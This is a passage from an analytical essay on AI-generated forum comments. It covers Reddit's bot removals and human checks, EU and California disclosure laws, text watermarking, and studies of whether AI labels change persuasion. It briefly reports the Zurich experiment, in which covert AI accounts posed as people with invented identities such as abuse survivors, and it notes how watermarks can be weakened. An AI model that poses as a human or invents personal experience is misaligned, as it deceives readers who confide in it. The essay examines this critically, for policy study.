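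A human check adds a similar burden, which is heaviest for operators who run many accounts and gain little from each. It is easiest for a marketer or researcher who runs a dozen accounts with care, so the check may have the least effect on the accounts that post the most convincing comments.

### What 100,000 removals a day can tell us

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before any user sees them. PPC Land corrected its own article to explain that the figure describes a long-standing operation and not an increase. The number is large, but it counts only the accounts that Reddit caught. If Reddit catches a share s of bot accounts, then

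accounts missed per day = 100,000 × (1 − s) / s

At a sensitivity of 99%, Reddit would miss about 1,000 accounts a day. At 90% it would miss about 11,000, and at 50% it would miss as many as it removes. Missed accounts also accumulate. If Reddit missed 1,000 a day and each stayed active for a year, about 365,000 would be active at any one time.

Two episodes give a rough idea of what share of careful operators' accounts Reddit catches. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, or 62%. In 2018 it banned 944 accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran online influence campaigns. Of these, 282 had earned karma, the points users receive for votes on their posts. Novaknown recounts that Reddit's routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282, or 51%, before its investigation began.

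Applying these rates to all 100,000 removals would be a mistake, because most of the accounts Reddit removes are probably crude spammers, which are much easier to catch. The rates could also be too high for careful operators in general, because they leave out campaigns that were never discovered. Novaknown says nobody caught the Zurich accounts, which overlooks the shadow bans. The 13 accounts that kept posting better support its argument that we can learn little about covert bots from the removal figure.

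Novaknown also searched for reports of Reddit taking down an influence operation between 2024 and 2026 and found none. In October 2026 alone, X suspended over 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iranian, Russian and Chinese networks. The lack of reports does not show whether Reddit had fewer such networks, looked less hard for them, or removed them without announcing it.

### People who have to prove that they are human

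A human check can reduce the harm of a false positive. Suppose Reddit wrongly flags a share f of human accounts, and a share r of those people cannot or will not complete the check. Reddit then wrongly restricts only f × r of its human users. Figures in Rijo (2026), *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years of open browsing*, put Reddit's logged-in visitors at about 53 million a day. If f were 0.1% and r were 10%, Reddit would ask about 53,000 of them for proof and wrongly restrict about 5,300. Without the check, it would have to either restrict all 53,000 or require stronger evidence before restricting an account.

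Some bots avoid restriction because their operators pass the human check. If Reddit flags 60% of a group of bots and the operators of half the flagged bots pass, it restricts only 30% of the group.

Real values for f and r would show how well this works, but the reports of Reddit's March and July announcements give no counts of people who failed a check, people Reddit wrongly restricted, or successful appeals. The closest figure is from July, when Social Media Today reported that Reddit had cut false positives by more than 40%. The article doesn't include the original number of errors, so a 40% cut could mean a drop from 1,000 to 600 or from 10,000 to 6,000. It mentions the figure alongside spam and hate speech, and the figure may not cover the human checks.

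The evidence about individuals is anecdotal and comes from other services. One Reddit user said she lost her Instagram account after the platform mistook her for a bot. She sent in videos of herself but could not recover the account or reach a person to appeal to. A puzzle meant to stop bots locked a Slashdot reader out of a car rental account. Another Slashdot reader believed Google's puzzles often rejected them for using Linux and an unusual browser.

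Privacy-conscious people may be especially likely to look automated. Slashdot readers noted that deleting a Reddit account leaves its posts up, so anyone who wants them gone has to delete them one by one, and hundreds of rapid deletions look like the work of a script. Privacy-conscious people are also among the least willing to complete a biometric check, so f and r may both be high for them.

According to PPC Land, Reddit also intends to use informal comments calling an account a bot as one of the signals that could trigger a check. Assenmacher and colleagues warned against this use of accusations because "bot" had become an insult for political opponents on Twitter. A group of users could call someone with an unpopular opinion a bot to try to get the account restricted, and Huffman's post did not describe any safeguards against this.

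Asking an accused user for a passkey is less harmful than deleting their comment, because most people can respond in a few seconds. But someone whose ordinary writing style attracts suspicion, like Jenny Campbell, could get these requests repeatedly. One Slashdot reader wanted to be able to reply "verified human" to people who dismissed their comments as AI, but a passkey would not prove who wrote the comments.

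### Privacy objections and Reddit's reply

Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site required identity documents. Slashdot readers predicted that checks on suspicious accounts would gradually become checks on everyone, and some argued that a company that sells its users' posts to AI developers would sell their identity data too. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) points out that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and blow the whistle. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit and helped relaunch Digg, thought something had to be done about fake content but wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors".

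Huffman replied that Reddit wants to know there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". He promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the check. He also called the checks rare.

The reply is convincing for passkeys because the device sends neither a face nor a name. Reddit therefore has no identity data to sell or lose, and users do not have to rely on a promise about that data. World ID requires users to trust a second company with a biometric scan, and they cannot easily check how the two companies keep their records separate.

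The objection is strongest for government documents, which Huffman described as the least secure, least private and least preferred option. Reddit uses outside services for these checks where the law requires them, as in the UK and Australia, and says it never sees the documents. These laws mainly concern users' ages, so people there may have to show a document even if they have never behaved like a bot, and Reddit's restraint in looking for bots does not protect their anonymity.

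The fear that checks would spread has partly come true. By July 2026, according to Hutchinson, Reddit was asking for verification from any account its systems considered potentially automated. This may be the March rule in practice, but "any" suggests more people than "rare" does, and Reddit's reported figures do not show how many it asks. Reddit had still not introduced a check for everyone.

In October, Huffman announced that Reddit would also become "a primarily logged-in experience". His reasons were a better product, better advertising, safety regulation and protection of Reddit's data from companies that copy it without permission. By Rijo's figures, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users were logged out. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that tests would begin outside the United States by the end of the year, that visitors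 from search engines would still see the page they had clicked on, and that users would not have to give their real names.

The change will do little about AI-written comments, because commenting already required an account. It targets programs that read Reddit, while the March policy targets programs that post. Logged-in reading could help Reddit recognise bots, since a person usually browses before replying and a simple posting program may not. It would also give Reddit a fuller record of what each account reads, including accounts that people created to seek advice anonymously. Reddit is bringing back an incognito mode in its app that keeps browsing separate from the user's account, but users cannot comment in that mode.

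## Disclosure laws and experiments on AI labels

Forums enforce their disclosure rules only on their own sites, by hiding comments or closing accounts, whereas disclosure laws can cover an operator on any site and impose fines. The EU's AI Act, whose disclosure duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, is among the most detailed of these laws.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the Act gives different duties to "providers", who develop an AI system and release it or put it to use under their own name, and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article in detail, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

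A provider whose AI system talks directly with people must design it so that they learn it is AI by the start of the interaction. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks as an example of such a system. An AI agent must identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, and must also name whoever it is acting for. Neither a line in the terms of service nor a vague word such as "assistant" counts as disclosure. Disclosure is not required if it is obvious that the system is AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, partly because people online are anonymous and models write so much like them.

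A provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must also put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a way to check for it. Standard editing, such as grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, is exempt, but paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning must be marked. The Commission's distinction is therefore close to the one between AI-edited and AI-generated text.

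Deployers must visibly label deepfakes (realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass as authentic) and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, so a spell-check or quick approval is not enough. The Commission also expects the responsible person's identity and contact details to be public, which few pseudonymous commenters would accept.

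That question does not arise for most people who paste AI text into a forum, because the Act does not count someone as a deployer if the use is purely personal and non-professional. This exemption seems to have widened while the Commission was writing the guidelines. Conventus Law, a legal news site, noted that a draft excluded someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final text omits that example and lists as exempt the deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity.

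The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. The Zurich experiment ended before Article 50 applied, but the Act might not require a similar one today to disclose its bots. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

### Marks that survive copying

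Text is harder to mark than a picture. A picture file can carry information about its origin, but a chatbot's reply loses any such information when someone copies it into a comment box. A watermark in the choice of words can survive copying. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, with a different split at each token, and the model favours one half. Someone who writes without the model will pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time.

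The probability that at least 70 of a comment's 100 tokens come from the favoured halves by chance is about 1 in 25,000. For at least 18 of 25 tokens, nearly the same proportion, it is about 2%. Short comments are therefore hard to identify with a watermark, as they are with detectors. But a watermark's false positive rate depends on the key and hardly at all on the writer's style, so it should be no higher for Jenny Campbell or someone writing in a second language than for other writers.

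A missing watermark would not be strong evidence that a person wrote a comment, because rewording weakens a watermark and an operator who runs a model on their own computer can turn it off.

### Delays, guidance and enforcement

Legislators delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, which had until 2 December to comply. Text published before August needs no label. The European Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July, and by early November it described them as adopted and had posted translations, according to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

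National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible if one company makes both the model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

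The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page, explains who can impose these fines but does not mention any having been imposed so far. The duties have applied for only four months, and regulators such as Slovenia's AKOS are still explaining them to providers.

A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so it has no obligations under Article 50. The Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The separate Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to society. Its suggested measures include prominent markings on realistic synthetic images, audio and video (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026), but not on text.

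### California's bot law and its successors

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019 and is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The operator must also intend to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

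The purpose test excludes most forum activity. A bot that poses as a person to argue about religion or teachers' pay is legal under this law unless its purpose is to sway an election. A bot that poses as a person but describes a product accurately may also be legal, because the law applies only if the bot is also used to deceive people about the content of its messages.

The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The Zurich accounts might not meet this definition because a researcher reviewed their comments. The law places no duty on online platforms to look for bots, label them or remove them. An earlier version of the bill would have required platforms to act on users' reports of suspected bots, and critics warned that people would lose their accounts because of false reports.

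Senate Bill 1001 has no penalties of its own, but California's attorney general can sue under the state's general unfair competition law and seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. People who have lost money can also sue under that law, but they cannot seek penalties. No enforcement action was widely reported in the first six years of Senate Bill 1001.

Newer American laws mostly concern businesses that talk to customers. Maine passed a law in 2025 requiring businesses to disclose their use of a chatbot if it could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a person. Utah's 2024 law requires a business to say that it is using AI if a customer asks. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Members of Congress introduced two general labelling bills in 2023, and neither passed.

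China has gone furthest, with rules from September 2025 that require both visible and metadata labels on all AI-generated content, including text. The rules, described in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), penalise people who remove labels and people who label human work as AI-generated. The second penalty addresses a form of false attribution that Article 50 and California's law do not cover.

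### Three accounts under the EU and California laws

| | EU, Article 50 | California, Senate Bill 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| Software argues about politics on a forum with no human approval | The provider must make it identify itself | Illegal only if it deceives people to influence a vote or a sale |
| A private person pastes in a chatbot's reply | No visible label; the chatbot's maker must mark the text invisibly | Does not apply, because a person runs the account |
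| Software runs an account that poses as a happy customer | The provider must make it identify itself | Illegal if it also deceives people about the product |
| An employee pastes AI text into such an account | A label only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest and lacks proper review | Probably does not apply |

In the first case, a company that sells a ready-made bot is the provider. An operator who builds one for their own use can also be a provider, but the definition refers to putting a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and a covert operator puts no name on it. Regulators would first have to find the operator. They would then have good reason to reject the argument that hiding one's name removes the duty, but no court has yet settled the point.

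A private person who passes on an AI system's output has no duty to identify it as AI, because the reader is not interacting with the system directly. The Commission warns companies not to exploit this by adding a token human check. But a real review by a person who is the main party to the conversation removes the duty, so an operator with an employee in that role has fewer duties than one without.

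Older consumer law is often stronger than AI disclosure law against covert marketing. EU law forbids traders from posing as consumers, and a 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones from customers who do not exist. These rules also apply when an employee pastes in AI-generated text or writes the text without AI.

### Whether a label weakens persuasion

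*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read one message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies that few people had strong opinions about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others were not told who wrote it. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

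Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, a label would remove less than a fifth of the message's effect. Messages labelled as AI were about one point less persuasive than those labelled as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the people given the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

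The result is good evidence about factual arguments on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers instructed the model to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and such arguments may work whoever makes them. The Zurich accounts, however, often argued from invented personal experience. If a comment that begins "as a survivor" carries an AI label, readers can tell from the label that the claim is false. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for human-sounding appeals. Their label also described the AI as an expert, which is more favorable than a forum's label would be.

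Earlier studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but did not affect whether people meant to use its advice. These findings are compatible with the new result, because people can think less of a message and still change their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British experiment in which labels made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

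A label can also mislead people about what is true. The Debrief reports on an experiment with more than 400 participants in which an AI label made false scientific posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. One experiment of that size is not enough to establish such a surprising pattern, but it shows why readers should not treat "AI-generated" as a judgment of accuracy.

### What a declared bot contributed

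The bot tested by Vuk and colleagues joined ten-minute online chats in which groups of four or five people discussed whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted one of the missing arguments, beginning "Have you considered".

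In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, the bot appeared as a moderator or an ordinary participant, with or without "AI" in its name. The table gives the change relative to groups without a bot, in standard deviations.

| How the bot appeared | Different arguments each person made | How representative people found the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | +0.23 | −0.19 |
| AI moderator | +0.15 | −0.19 |
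| Participant | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| AI participant | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |

The moderator labelled as AI helped, and the difference between it and the unlabelled moderator was small enough to be chance. The bot that took part as an ordinary participant had no measurable effect, whether or not it was labelled as AI. It had helped in the first experiment, so the result for participant bots is unstable. People in every group with a bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, although the balance of comments between them did not change.

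The experiment is evidence for using a declared bot with a defined job, rather than for filling threads with AI commenters. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves and the model only chose which were missing, so the experiment shows how people respond to an account labelled AI but not to AI-generated arguments.

### What happens to unlabelled text

Labels also affect how people see unlabeled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images, picked at random, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

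Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased that of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05. A larger study of political news posts, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found the same effect on unlabelled images across two experiments with 11,044 participants. It also found that labelling an image made people less likely to believe the accompanying claim, even if the claim was true.

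When some AI-generated comments are labelled, it is reasonable to trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more. Suppose that 10 of a forum's 100 comments are AI-generated and five of those are labelled. Five of the remaining 95 are AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled comment is AI-generated is about 5%, compared with 10% if none were labelled. But readers who trust unlabelled comments more will also trust those five more, even though their authors chose not to disclose that they were AI-generated.

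The German figures allow a rough estimate of when this does more harm than good. If labels cover a share c of AI items, those items lose 0.27 each and the rest gain about 0.05, so the average AI item becomes more believable when

0.05 × (1 − c) > 0.27 × c

which is true when c is below about one in six. The estimate assumes that the spillover stays the same size at any coverage, but it would probably shrink if people saw fewer labels. The experiment tested only 50% coverage, and it tested pictures, so the threshold for comments could be quite different.

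Even AI-generated pictures often go unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026 and found that only 33% of the deepfakes experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects had a platform label. When they uploaded AI content that still carried standard origin marks, the platforms labelled 61% of it. Text comments usually carry no such mark, and people who run bots covertly will not declare them.

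Explaining the gaps in labelling to readers may not help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on fact-checking labels, in which people found unlabelled items more credible even after learning how the labelling worked. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used human-written Airbnb profiles. Participants placed less trust in profiles attributed to AI only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Forum readers increasingly believe they are reading a similar mix.

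Knowing that AI is available can also make people more suspicious of one another. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 680 Americans held discussions in groups of five, and some groups had AI writing tools. Participants in those groups thought that 38–44% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without the tools. Yet among people who could consult a chatbot, only 13–16% of comments overlapped directly with its text. A general notice that a forum allows AI could have a similar effect, since it gives readers a reason for suspicion without identifying who uses AI.

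### A right to know

Even if labels don't make messages less persuasive, there is a case for requiring them. The Commission's guidelines refer to autonomy, dignity and a "right to be informed", and say people need the information to decide how far to trust an interaction. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions about policies, but not whether people would have read the message, answered it, or told its author something private. They note that disclosure serves purposes besides reducing persuasion.

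Someone who describes their own abuse on a forum to an undisclosed AI posing as a fellow survivor has confided in a person who does not exist. The advice they receive may be good, and their opinion of it may be the same as it would have been with a label, but they did not agree to discuss their abuse with an AI. A reader who wants to know how to reset a router has much less at stake, because they can test the answer themselves.

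A disclosure rule can also penalise honesty, as the EA Forum's first policy did, which is a reason to limit the duty to disclose. Møller and colleagues propose labelling text copied directly from a model, but not necessarily a draft that someone revised with its help, which would spare most honest writers.

Jaidka and Ahmed instead object that disclosure rules alone cannot deal with the way AI builds credibility, and they want audits of how it does so. Their argument applies well to comments that cite laws and research, because readers cannot learn from a label whether the citations are accurate. It is weaker for invented biographies, which a label would expose if the operator were made to attach one.
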